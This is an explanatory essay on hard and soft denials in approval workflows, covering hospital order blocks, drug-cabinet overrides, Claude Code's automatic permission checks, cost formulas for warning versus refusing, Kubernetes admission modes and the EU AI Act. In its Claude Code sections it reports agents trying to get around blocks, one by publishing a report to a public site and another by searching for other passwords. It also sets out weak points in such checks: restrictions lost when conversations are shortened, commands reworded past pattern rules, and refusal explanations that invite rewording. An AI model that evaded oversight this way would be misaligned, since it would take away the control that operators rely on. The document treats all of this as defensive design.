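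Some clinicians avoid the blocked route. In one study covered by Powers and colleagues, a hospital made doctors record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. They recorded it no more often than before, and some said they had stopped using the template. In another, the researchers suspected that clinicians were entering false values to stay below the threshold that would trigger a block. A compulsory pain assessment led many to click through by the fastest path, even when this produced contradictory records. False values and contradictory records are worse than missing answers because the next person to open the record may believe them.

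Avoidance isn't always deliberate. In North Carolina, 38% of the orders outside the guidelines had approval from someone other than the designated specialists, or from nobody, so the block was less strict in practice than the rule required. A senior doctor emailed 18 of the clinicians to ask why. Three had not known about the requirement, and two said the patient had refused laxatives but the chart did not show it. The share of orders that went around the specialists fell from 53% in the first month to 33% in the sixth. The feedback may have helped, but the study included only 85 orders, so the monthly figures are rough.

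The third side effect is pressure to remove the rule. A block that causes trouble every day gives people a reason to campaign against it, and if it allows no exceptions, the only legitimate way around it is to have it removed. TechTarget reports that the better-accepted blocks in the review came with quick responses to complaints, and one study credited its success to how rarely the block appeared. In software development, people can often remove the check themselves. Anthropic reports that permission prompts were pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, toward switching off all permission checks.

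A hospital can also limit delays by enforcing the rule only when someone is available to lift it. Rader, Philip and colleagues (2026) describe a block on *C. difficile* test orders at UMass Memorial Medical Center that required a specialist's approval only from 7 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. Over about a year, the block appeared 432 times for 214 patients, and the hospital performed 79 tests. Twenty were positive, so the exceptions seem to have let through some tests that mattered. The hospital accepted that clinicians could order the same tests without approval outside those hours.

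### Emergency exceptions and hospital medicine cabinets

Some requests are too urgent even for a phone call, so many blocks have an emergency exception. Hospitals have long used one in the automated dispensing cabinets that store medicines on the ward. Normally a pharmacist checks the order before a nurse can take the drug, but in an emergency the nurse can use an override to open the cabinet without that check.

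The nurses' association AORN, in *Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe*, advises overriding an automated dispensing cabinet (ADC) only when even a short delay would put the patient at risk. Actual use is often much broader. A study of a pediatric emergency department, summarized by the US health research agency AHRQ, found that overrides were often avoidable and not for emergencies. Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reviewed 54 publications on these cabinets and found similar problems, caused partly by queues and unclear rules.

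People come to use an exception more loosely because nearly every use of it turns out well. A nurse who overrides once to avoid a queue sees that the patient is fine, and the next override feels more normal. Eventually the log fills with routine entries, and a manager can no longer pick out the overrides that should be questioned. The hard requirement then works like a soft one, because staff can dismiss it by using the override.

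Most careless overrides do no harm. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analyzed 583 reports of errors involving overrides, after excluding those where the override was clinically justified. More than three quarters of the errors reached the patient, but only two caused harm. These are reports of errors, so they don't show how many overrides went well. But they suggest why the habit is hard to break, since a nurse could override for years without seeing anyone hurt.

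One of the rare disasters happened at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville in 2017. A nurse wanted the sedative Versed and typed "VE" into the dispensing cabinet, which listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. When Versed did not appear, the nurse used the override, which gave access to more drugs, and searched for "VE" again. The nurse then took out vecuronium, which paralyzes the muscles, and the patient died (Becker's Hospital Review's *ISMP urges enhanced safety measures for dispensing cabinets*). A red box on the screen had stated that the drug should go with an urgent order, but the cabinet opened anyway, according to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*.

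The nurse was looking for one sedative, but the override gave access to a long list of other drugs, with only a warning as a safeguard. Two manufacturers have since added a search that requires the first five letters of a drug's name, though each hospital has to turn it on.

A hospital can also keep the exception narrow from the start. *Automated Dispensing Machines* (Holder, 2007) describes a hospital that approved a short list of emergency drugs, including concentrated sugar solution and nitroglycerin tablets, which nurses could take without an order. The hospital also audited the reasons staff typed for overrides, one of which was "I'm about to go home." But an audit works only if the right person is logged in. In a survey reported in *Nurses´ perceptions of automated dispensing cabinets*, 49 of 52 operating-room nurses agreed that colleagues took medicines every day while someone else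 was logged in.

The company with the customer database might also need an emergency exception if, for example, a faulty table takes down the whole service at 3 a.m. and the quickest repair is to delete it. The engineer on call could lift the block for that one command on that one table for an hour, and a colleague would read the entry the next morning. An exception that gave the agent general permission to delete things until the emergency was over would repeat the mistake in the cabinet's design.

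### Hard and soft denials in Claude Code

Claude Code's automatic mode combines several kinds of refusal in one product. As described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, each action passes through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies usually settles the matter:

1. The software looks for a matching rule that the user or company has written. A rule can allow the action, deny it or make the software ask.
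2. Actions that only read data, and edits to files in the project folder, generally go ahead.
3. An AI model, the automatic check, judges nearly everything else.

The check then has its own order of rules, which Anthropic writes in ordinary sentences instead of code.

| Order | Rule | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard denial | Sending secrets to an outside site | Blocks the action, whatever the user has asked for |
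| 2 | Soft denial | Releasing software to production | Blocks the action unless one of the next two applies |
| 3 | Exception | A routine release that the company has listed | Lifts a soft denial |
| 4 | Explicit instruction | The user describes this exact action | Lifts a soft denial |

Both kinds of denial are hard requirements for the agent, which can't dismiss them, but the user's instructions can lift a soft denial and not a hard one. By default, the only hard denial covers sending data outside, while the soft denials cover many kinds of destructive action. This division makes sense if users are entitled to delete their own work but may have no authority to give away a company's secrets, though Anthropic does not explain it in these terms.

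Neither kind of denial applies once a user leaves automatic mode. A company's soft denials are weaker still, because a developer can lift them by adding a personal exception. For a rule that no developer can get around, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the company's central settings. That rule takes effect at the first step, before the check sees the action, and applies in every mode.

Those deny rules compare a command's text with a pattern, so they may miss the same action written differently. The automatic check is based on what a command would do, which makes it harder to evade by accident, but it is sometimes wrong. Using both covers some of the gaps. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents, and leave the rest to the check.

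A company can also weaken the rules by accident. An administrator's list of soft denials replaces all the built-in ones unless it includes a special marker that keeps them. Someone who only wanted to add a rule about the customer database could therefore remove the rule about production releases. Anthropic provides a command that shows which rules are in force.

### Why "clean up the repo" is not permission

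Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up the repo" (the folder holding a project's code and history), and the agent decides to force-push. This would overwrite the shared copy of the history with the agent's version and could erase a colleague's work. A soft denial blocks the force-push because the user asked only for a general cleanup. If the user had written "force-push this branch", the check would have allowed it.

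The first request names a goal that the agent could reach in many ways, most of them harmless. A user who types it may be thinking of deleting old drafts and may not know that the agent could force-push, so the request is no evidence that they accept the risk. A user who names the action and the branch has shown that they know what will happen and which branch it will affect. The check therefore treats only what the user specified as authorized, and the agent's own choices remain unauthorized even if they serve the user's goal.

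Naming only the type of action doesn't lift the block. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" isn't enough because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval normally covers one action, so the next force-push needs a new approval. Approval also doesn't extend to details that the agent fills in. In one incident that Anthropic logged, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user hadn't specified which job, and the one the agent guessed might have belonged to someone else.

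Restrictions can be general. If a user writes "don't push", the check blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. The one loophole is that the software shortens long conversations, and if it removes the message containing the restriction, the check stops enforcing it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a guarantee.

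In the database example, "tidy up the customer records" would not authorize deleting the phone numbers, while "delete the phone-number column from the production customer table" would. But even a specific instruction shows only that the user wants the action, not that the action is safe. The phone numbers may not have a backup, so a company that cares about recovery has to ask for one separately.

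The rule is also hard to apply. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions so that it would not treat vague requests as consent, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### When the refusals pile up

After the check refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can't change these limits. Automatic mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. Anthropic describes the fallback as protection against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user would not want. It also helps when the check is wrong, often because it hasn't been configured with the servers and storage the company trusts.

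After a series of blocks, the fallback sends the hardest cases to a person, who may be worse at judging them. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automatic check did, and an agent that repeats a bad idea often enough will reach the weaker reviewer. The person may pay more attention than the testers did, since a prompt after a long time without one is unusual, but Anthropic has published no results for prompts that follow a series of blocks. It would help if the prompt showed what the check had refused and why.

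Claude Code can't ask for approval when nobody is at the keyboard. In Anthropic's first account of automatic mode, it ended such a run at the limit. In the current version, the action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work. Outside automatic mode, an unattended run also refuses any action that would need a person's approval, unless the user has arranged another way to approve it. A rule to "ask first" is therefore a hard requirement at night, when nobody is there to approve, and a soft one during the day, the reverse of the arrangement at UMass Memorial. This suits a coding agent because its work can usually wait until morning.

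### What an agent does after a refusal

A refused agent can often supply what is missing without involving anyone. For example, Claude Code blocks a command to delete a folder if the command contains a placeholder instead of the folder's name and nothing in the conversation shows what the placeholder stands for. In that case there is no way to tell what the command would delete. The user can clear the block by naming the exact folder, but the agent can also clear it by running the command again with the name written out.

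This hard requirement makes the agent declare which folder it will delete. The declaration can't contradict the action, because the computer deletes the folder named in the command. The retry requires nothing from the user. The deletion may still be unwise, and the agent could name the wrong folder, but anyone checking the command can now see which folder it is.

Most of the answers an agent might leave out can't be made part of the command itself, though requiring the name of a backup that the software can look up comes close. If the agent couldn't find a backup, it would learn something important about the action it was planning.

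Agents also respond to obstacles by looking for another way to finish the task. When an upload to one of Anthropic's internal drives failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the automatic check stopped it. In another case, an agent that could not log in to a service began searching the computer for other passwords. Both agents were persisting with a task, which users normally want and which requires no hostile purpose, but they did not treat the obstacle as a limit on what they were allowed to do.

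Claude Code therefore attaches an instruction to each refusal, telling the agent to respect the boundary and look for a safer approach instead of a way around it. This instruction is a soft measure, since the agent may not follow it. The protection comes from checking the next attempt as strictly as the first and judging attempts by their effects. Using a database account without permission to delete prevents several ways of deleting the column, while blocking a single command prevents only one.

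Telling an agent exactly what is missing lets it fix an honest omission at once, but also helps an agent that is only looking for wording that will pass. In most sessions Claude Code gives the agent the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration", without a written explanation. The company can safely explain everything about a missing backup, because its software checks the answer. It should be more careful about explaining a refusal that rests on a judgment, such as whether a change looks risky, because the agent might get the same command approved by rewording its request.

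At Gusto, about 10% of sessions in automatic mode since mid-May 2026 included at least one refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is effective without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate refusals of dangerous actions from wrongful ones. A company could tell them apart by reading a sample of the refused requests and noting whether the agent then supplied an answer, chose a safer method, gave up on something useful or tried the same thing another way.

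## Calculating whether to warn or to refuse

Refusing a request is worthwhile if the harm prevented would cost more than the work delayed or lost. A company with rough estimates of both can compare them with a short formula, illustrated below with invented dollar amounts. In the example, a request arrives without its safety declaration, and the company can either pass the request to the reviewer with a warning or refuse it until the declaration arrives.

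| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an undeclared request is harmful | Varies |
| H | Average harm if a harmful request runs | $10,000 |
| c | Catch rate, the share of harmful requests the reviewer stops after a warning | 5%, 17% or 70% |
| r | Cost of reviewing a request with a warning | $2 |
| d | Cost of declaring and resubmitting, including any later review | $20 |
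| m | Share of harmful requests that run despite the hard requirement | 30% |
| a | Share of harmless requests lost because of the requirement | 2% |
| B | Value of a harmless request | $500 |

A company that warns pays for the review and for the harmful requests that the reviewer lets through:

Cost of warning = r + p(1 − c)H

A company that refuses pays for the resubmission, for the harmful requests that run anyway, and for the harmless ones that never run or run too late to be useful:

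Cost of refusing = d + pmH + (1 − p)aB

A harmful request can still run under a hard requirement if its declaration is false, or if the declaration is true but the reviewer approves the request anyway. The formula leaves out harmless requests that a reviewer wrongly rejects after a warning, so it somewhat understates the downside of warnings.

Refusing is the cheaper choice when

p(1 − c − m)H > (d − r) + (1 − p)aB

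The left side is the extra harm that refusing prevents, and the right side is the extra cost of refusing instead of warning. With the values in the table, the answer depends on p and c. At a catch rate of 17%, which Anthropic's testers managed early in a session, refusing is cheaper once p exceeds about 0.53%. At 5%, their rate after 50 or more prompts, the threshold falls to about 0.43%. At 70%, refusing costs the company more without preventing any extra harm, because the reviewer already stops as many harmful requests as the requirement does.

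In the database example, 200 requests arrive without a declaration and 6 of them are harmful, so p is 3%. At a catch rate of 17%, warning about all 200 costs $400 in reviews and an average of $49,800 in harm. Refusing them costs $4,000 in resubmissions, $18,000 in harm and $1,940 in lost work. The total is $50,200 for warning and $23,940 for refusing, so the company should refuse.

### What moves the threshold

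The threshold is sensitive to some of these guesses. The next table keeps the catch rate at 17% and changes one other value at a time.

| Change to the example | Refuse if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53% |
| A harmful request costs $1,000 instead of $10,000 | 5.2% |
| A harmful request costs $100,000 | 0.05% |
| The agent resubmits by itself, for $3 instead of $20 | 0.21% |
| The requirement loses 10% of harmless requests instead of 2% | 1.3% |
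| 60% of harmful requests run anyway, instead of 30% | 1.2% |

If software can look up the backup that the agent names, d may even be lower than r, because nobody has to read anything.

The value of m is the most questionable. Suppose the agent responds to refusals by writing "can be undone" on every request, and this reassures the reviewer. If 90% of harmful requests then run, compared with 83% under the warning, the hard requirement does worse whatever the value of H, and its disadvantage grows as H increases.

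Few tests measure both m and a, but Hossain and colleagues come close in their test of an automatic block on actions that break a user's instructions. For one of their agents, m was about 12% and a was about 4%. With these rates, the example's threshold is 0.52%, almost the same as before, because the lower m and the higher a nearly cancel out.

When part of the record of the agent's actions is missing, m rises to about 15% and a to about 12%, which moves the threshold to about 1.1%. These rates come from a program that checked what an action would do. A form that only checks whether a field has been filled in would probably have a much higher m.

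### When a missing declaration is evidence

The p in the formula is the chance of harm among undeclared requests, which can differ a lot from the base rate among all requests. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the declaration is missing from 90% of the harmful ones and 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration missing | 9 | 297 | 2.9% |
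| Declaration present | 1 | 693 | 0.1% |

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. The odds of harm start at 1 to 99. A missing declaration is three times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones, so it triples the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%.

If the declaration were missing from 30% of both groups, its absence would not help identify harmful requests, and p would stay at 1%. A badly designed form could cause this. If the declaration were missing from only 10% of the harmful requests and 30% of the others, p would fall to about 0.3%, and the company would do better to examine the requests that do have a declaration.

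An agent might leave the backup question blank because it looked for a backup and found none, or because it never thought about backups. Either way, the reviewer could learn something from the blank. A hard requirement removes this signal, but the software can preserve some of it by showing the reviewer that the agent answered only after a refusal.

Most warnings can be wrong even when the evidence behind them is good. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes this point about alarms that warn drivers of an impending crash. Collisions are so rare that only a small share of alarms may be true, even if the system detects most real dangers and rarely sounds an alarm when there is no danger.

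The same is true of a much better signal than a blank field. Suppose a program flags 99% of harmful database requests and only 1% of harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, half of its warnings are false. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 91% of the same program's warnings are false.

Whether to refuse depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake as well as the chance that a warning is true. At 2.9%, about 97 of every 100 refusals would block harmless requests, but refusing is still cheaper in the example because a harmful request costs $10,000 and a needless refusal costs about $30. If a needless refusal delayed a patient's medicine, the same 2.9% chance could easily justify only a warning.

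### Acting, asking and staying silent

Comparing expected losses to find a threshold is an established method in software design. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied it to LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to make an appointment or see the calendar. It then had to decide whether to open the calendar unasked.

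Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes: acting when the user wanted help, acting when the user did not, and doing nothing in each of those cases. The program should act if the probability is above the point where acting and doing nothing have the same expected value. That point is

threshold = L / (L + G)

where L is the loss from acting when the user did not want it, and G is the gain from acting when the user did.

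The rule for refusing has the same form. In the example, refusing a harmless request costs $28 more than a warning, with $18 in extra handling and an average of $10 in lost work. At a catch rate of 17%, refusing a harmful request gains $5,282 over a warning. Dividing the $28 loss by the sum of the loss and the gain, $5,310, again gives a threshold of 0.53%. The threshold is low because the possible gain is almost 190 times the possible loss.

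LookOut could also ask the user. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so it is best when the probability that the user wants the action is neither high nor low. There are then two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. An approval workflow has a similar third option, letting the request run without review. The expected loss is then pH, because nobody stops any requests.

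| Catch rate after a warning | Let it run | Warn | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | p below 0.03% | p above 0.03% | Never |
| 17% | p below 0.12% | p from 0.12% to 0.53% | p above 0.53% |
| 5% | p below 0.40% | p from 0.40% to 0.43% | p above 0.43% |

As the catch rate falls, the range of risk where a warning is the best choice shrinks from both sides. A warning that people mostly ignore still costs $2 to review, so the company might as well say nothing about low-risk requests, and it needs to refuse riskier ones. Below a catch rate of about 4.7%, warning is never the cheapest of the three options. Anthropic's testers had a catch rate of 5% late in their sessions, barely above that threshold.

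Herley's argument for ignoring security advice is based on a simpler version of this calculation. Its limit of about one second of effort a day assumes that the advice always works. If the advice prevented only 17% of the attacks, the limit would be about 0.17 seconds.

The comparison with LookOut is limited because LookOut asked users about their own intentions, which they knew. A reviewer who is warned that nobody has confirmed a backup may not know whether one exists, and reading the warning carefully does little to help. The agent or a database administrator may be able to answer, so a refusal that sends the question to one of them can be more useful than a warning to the reviewer.

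The harm from asking also depends on timing. Horvitz noted that an unwanted interruption does more damage when the user is deep in another task. He observed that users took longer to be ready for help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. A company could likewise hold non-urgent requests until the reviewer reaches a break, which would reduce r and perhaps raise c.

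### Each warning makes the others weaker

The formula treats each request separately, but the catch rate depends on how many warnings the reviewer gets. With more warnings, the reviewer sees more repetition and has less time for each one. If most of the added warnings are false, the reviewer also has less reason to believe the next one. A rule that looks worthwhile on its own can therefore do harm when it is added to fifty others.

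Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, describe human attention as a scarce resource that security software consumes. Every false alarm or needless question harms everyone else who needs the same user's attention, an effect economists call a negative externality.

Suppose a reviewer gets 50 warnings a day, each with a 0.5% chance of being about a harmful request. The expected harm behind each warning is then $50. The reviewer catches 10% of harmful requests, and every additional daily warning lowers this by 0.2 percentage points. (These figures are also invented.)

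A team that adds a 51st warning sees a benefit of about $5, since the reviewer has roughly a 10% chance of preventing an expected $50 of harm. The review costs $2, so the warning seems worth adding. But it also lowers the catch rate on the other 50 warnings from 10% to 9.8%, which adds $5 in expected harm. The company loses about $2 overall, and the team may never notice.

The team also has a reason to add the warning anyway, because if something goes wrong, the team can point to it, while the reviewer has to explain the approval. Böhme and Grossklags discuss a Pigovian tax as a remedy, which is a charge equal to the cost that an action imposes on others. A company could charge each team's budget $5 per warning, or give each team a fixed number of warnings a month. A fixed number is easier to run, since nobody knows the right price, but teams might leave out something serious to save their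 allowance.

Each warning makes the others less effective, which is a reason to refuse that the basic formula leaves out. If the agent can fix a missing declaration itself, the refusal uses none of the reviewer's attention, and the remaining warnings become more effective. But as the catch rate recovers, the case for turning those warnings into refusals weakens. In the example, a rise in the catch rate from 5% to 17% moves the threshold from 0.43% back to 0.53%. The company should therefore tighten its rules one at a time, starting with the requests that have the highest expected harm, and recalculate after each change.

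The calculation should also measure how well the warning and the reviewer perform together. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 finding by Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when false alarms are relatively few. A more sensitive rule produces more true warnings, but the reviewer can still end up stopping fewer harmful requests.

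### When to check an agent's progress

So far the company has been deciding about one request at a time, but an agent's work consists of many steps. A reviewer could check after every step, only at the end, or at some points in between. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out the schedule that takes the least time.

The model assumes that a mistake spoils every step after it. Even an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes ten steps without a mistake only about 35% of the time. Each check takes time, but a late check leaves the user with more steps to search and the agent with more steps to redo. A program uses the chance that each step succeeds and the time needed for checking, searching and redoing, and works backward from the last step to find the best places to stop and check.

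The researchers tested the schedule on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time on average when people checked along the way (229 seconds) than when they checked only at the end (265 seconds). Most participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

Nearly all of the time saved came from early mistakes, where the checks cut the time by about 29%. They saved about 2% for mistakes in the middle and added 4.5% for late ones. People also spent 38% less time on each check because they had fewer steps to consider. This suggests a reviewer could judge a few well-placed requests better than one long list at the end, though the study measured speed more than the quality of decisions.

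The result applies to agents that fail often. Six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look. A reviewer who finds one harmful request in a hundred would benefit far less from each check and would probably become less attentive. The study compared the schedule only with checking at the end, so a simple rule such as "check every four steps" might have done as well.

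More importantly for a hard requirement, Zhou and colleagues account only for lost time. Their agent can always redo a step, but redoing the deletion of a phone-number column does not restore the numbers. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest exploring compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. In the database example, such a check would stop the agent before any permanent deletion in production, even if none was scheduled there.

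### Unknown odds, permanent losses and adversaries

The company usually does not know p, but it may not need a precise figure, because it only has to know whether p is above or below the threshold. Suppose its engineers think p is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3%. If the company refuses and p is 0.2%, it wastes about $17 per request compared with warning. If it warns and p is 3%, it wastes about $131 per request compared with refusing. Both costs change in proportion to p, so the company can use the average of the two guesses, 1.6%, and refuse.

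Ruling out a problem takes a lot of data. The company would have to examine about 570 undeclared requests without finding a harmful one before it could be 95% confident that p is below 0.53%. Running the rule in log-only mode would at least count the undeclared requests. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from published error rates for similar agents and updating them after each success or failure. That works well for common mistakes, but a rare disaster may not appear in the record for years.

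Rare disasters also distort the estimate of H. If 99 out of 100 harmful requests cost $1,000 each to repair and the hundredth destroys data worth $901,000, the average is $10,000, but a company that has seen only the small losses would set H at $1,000. Its threshold would be 5.2% instead of 0.53%, and with p at 3% it would choose to warn when it should refuse.

An average may also be the wrong measure when a loss is permanent. A large company can absorb a $901,000 loss and come out ahead over many requests, but a small one might close before it could benefit from the savings on later requests. It makes sense for such a company to set a separate rule for losses it could not survive and use the formula for the rest. Loss of life or of people's private records raises a further problem, because the company chooses H but other people suffer the harm.

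The formula is least reliable against an adversary. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page can also tell the agent how to fill in the form. Harmful requests would then have complete declarations, and a missing declaration would suggest an honest mistake, so a company that estimated *p* and *m* from past accidents would be wrong about both. An attacker could also lower *c* by triggering dozens of harmless warnings before the harmful request, or raise *a* by causing so many refusals that the company switches off the rule.

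A check is more reliable when it does not depend on the requester's honesty, as with a test restore of the backup or a database account without permission to delete. A company that expects attacks should calculate m for the strongest attack it can devise in testing, not for the average request.

### Where the law decides

For some uses of AI, the law determines the choice. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI according to risk, and its Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

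Most of Article 14 leaves open whether a gap should lead to a warning or a refusal. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. An organization may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This is a hard requirement because one reviewer's approval is not enough, however confident that reviewer is. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

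These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. A system on the market before the relevant date generally must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. Only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

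A fixed rule makes sense here because a false match mainly harms the person the system misidentified. An organization that counted only its own losses would set H too low and conclude that a warning was enough.

Whether the reviewers work separately also matters. If each of two reviewers catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and defers to it, together they catch only about 60%. If each catches only 17%, two independent reviewers would still catch only about 31%.

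## Testing a requirement before enforcing it

Most of the numbers in a cost calculation are guesses until the company has tried the rule on real requests. It can do this in stages, starting in log-only mode, which just records what the rule would have stopped, then moving to a warning and finally to a refusal. Each step calls for different evidence:

- Before warning reviewers, the company needs to know that the rule picks out the right requests and that enough of them are harmful to be worth a reviewer's time.
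- Before refusing requests, it needs to know that reviewers still approve too many harmful ones after a clear warning, and that the agent can supply the missing declaration when the request is harmless.
- After it starts refusing, it needs to keep checking that the rule works and that nobody is going around it.

### Audit, warn and enforce in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers, has all three stages built in. It runs programs in units called pods. Before it creates a pod, an admission controller checks the request and admits or rejects it, as a reviewer would. One set of rules limits a pod's power over its host machine, so that an attacker who takes over the pod can't easily take over the machine.

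An older version of these rules had no trial stage. It rejected every pod that no policy covered, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-2579* (2021), the design document for its replacement. Administrators therefore had to write policies for everything before they switched it on, and they could not do a dry run first. Kubernetes has since removed the old system. The new one has three modes:

| Mode | What happens to a pod that breaks the rule |
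|---|---|
| Audit | Kubernetes admits the pod and adds a note to its log |
| Warn | Kubernetes admits the pod and shows the user a warning |
| Enforce | Kubernetes rejects the pod |

An administrator can use several modes at once, each with a different level of strictness. For example, Kubernetes can reject pods that use known ways to gain extra privileges, and only warn about pods that break a much stricter standard. The warnings show what would stop working if the administrator enforced the stricter standard. Kubernetes (2021) describes preparing for stricter enforcement as the typical use of warn mode.

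Kubernetes' official guide, *Migrate from PodSecurityPolicy to the Built-In PodSecurity Admission Controller*, recommends starting with a dry run, which checks the pods running at that moment. This misses scheduled jobs that aren't running then, so the administrator next leaves audit or warn mode on for a while, which the guide calls "soak time". If unexpected violations turn up, the administrator fixes the programs or chooses a more lenient level before enforcing the rule. The company with the customer database has the same problem, because a quiet week of logs would not include an agent's quarterly cleanup.

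Kubernetes is also designed to warn someone who can fix the problem. People usually submit a template, and a program creates the pods from it, so a warning about the pod itself would reach only that program. Audit and warn modes therefore check the template as well. In the database example, both the reviewer and the agent should receive the warning, because the agent can look for a backup.

Administrators can exempt certain users or parts of the system, but they must list each exemption. The design document warns of "exemptions creep", in which every new kind of exemption makes it harder to understand what the policy still covers. Kubernetes counts the exempt requests (Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission*), so administrators can see whether the number is growing.

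A rule can also fail because of an error in the rule itself. When this happens, Kubernetes rejects the request by default, though the administrator can choose to ignore the error (Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*). A company should count these errors during the trial, since each one could wrongly block a request once the company enforces the rule.

Gatekeeper is an add-on that lets administrators write their own rules for Kubernetes. Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* includes a dry run of a Gatekeeper rule that requires a label on each section of the system, much as an approval workflow might require a safety declaration. The dry run lists every section without the label and shows which label is missing, but rejects nothing.

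The same rule can be strict in one place and lenient in another. Open Policy Agent's *Enforcement points in Gatekeeper* describes rejecting violations in tests before release but only warning about them in the live system, which limits the damage if the rule is faulty. The company could likewise start by refusing undeclared changes to its test database, where a wrongful refusal would do little harm. Even after a rule is strictly enforced, Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends temporarily switching from rejecting violations back to warnings or a dry run during major changes such as a platform upgrade.

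### Trials that nobody finishes

A trial stage makes it easier to introduce a requirement, but many organizations never go on to enforce it. One example is the Content Security Policy, in which a website gives browsers a list of the places its pages may load scripts and other content from. If an attacker inserts a script from somewhere else, the browser blocks it. A list that leaves out a legitimate source breaks part of the website, so browsers also offer a report-only mode, in which the page works as usual and the browser reports each violation to an address the website has chosen.

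*Complex Security Policy?*, by Roth, Barron and colleagues, tracked these policies from 2012 to 2018 using archived copies of 10,000 popular websites. Of the 449 sites that tested content restrictions in report-only mode, 251 (56%) never enforced any. Some of these sites may have learned that a policy would break too much, which is a useful result.

Many other sites enforced a policy without a public trial. Report-only mode was much less common than enforcement, and even fewer sites used both at once, which is the preferred way to test a stricter policy. Roth and colleagues suspect that this lack of testing is a main reason the enforced policies were so lax.

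*Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found that enforced policies were still far more common than report-only ones. Of the 819,002 websites that responded, 170,057 had enforced policies and 9,979 had report-only policies. Of the enforced policies, 46.8% allowed scripts written directly into the page, which removes much of the protection. Only 4.8% named an address for reports, so most owners would not hear from browsers when a policy wrongly blocked something. Helme runs a company that sells such reporting, and the survey covered only home pages, but the gap between enforced and report-only policies is very large.

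Email has a similar system called DMARC. The owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes an instruction for messages that claim to come from the domain but fail a check of their origin. The instruction can be to deliver them as usual while the owner monitors the failures, to quarantine them, for instance in a spam folder, or to reject them. Helme found a DMARC record for 398,597 websites:

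| Instruction | Share of websites with a record |
|---|---|
| Monitor only | 51.4% |
| Quarantine | 25.1% |
| Reject | 23.4% |

These figures come from a single survey, so some of the owners who only monitor may have started recently. But *10 Years of Web Security* (2026), from Helme's company, Report URI, blames a lack of follow-up, because someone has to go back and finish the configuration. Owners have little reason to hurry. If they start rejecting messages and have forgotten about an outside service that sends their invoices, customers stop getting them and complain. Owners who keep monitoring may never hear about the forged messages that still get through.

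A company can avoid this by giving the trial an owner and an end date. On that date, the owner has to enforce the rule, change it or delete it.

### Chrome's warning for insecure sites

Google took several years to make a similar change in Chrome. When a website uses HTTP instead of the encrypted HTTPS, anyone who controls the network can read or alter its pages. For years, Chrome only marked these sites "Not Secure" in the address bar. On October 21, 2026, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that Chrome now asks all users by default for permission before it makes an insecure connection.

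They give three reasons why the label was not enough. People may not notice it. Many insecure connections immediately redirect to a secure page, so Chrome never has time to show the label. Above all, the label appears only after the connection has exposed the user's data. A notice in an approval workflow has the same flaw if it arrives after the deletion.

Google widened the group of users in steps:

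| When | Who got the warning |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Users who turned it on |
| Chrome 141, in 2025 | A small percentage of users, as an experiment |
| Earlier in 2026 | Users who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection, over a billion people |
| October 2026 | Everyone, unless they turn it off |

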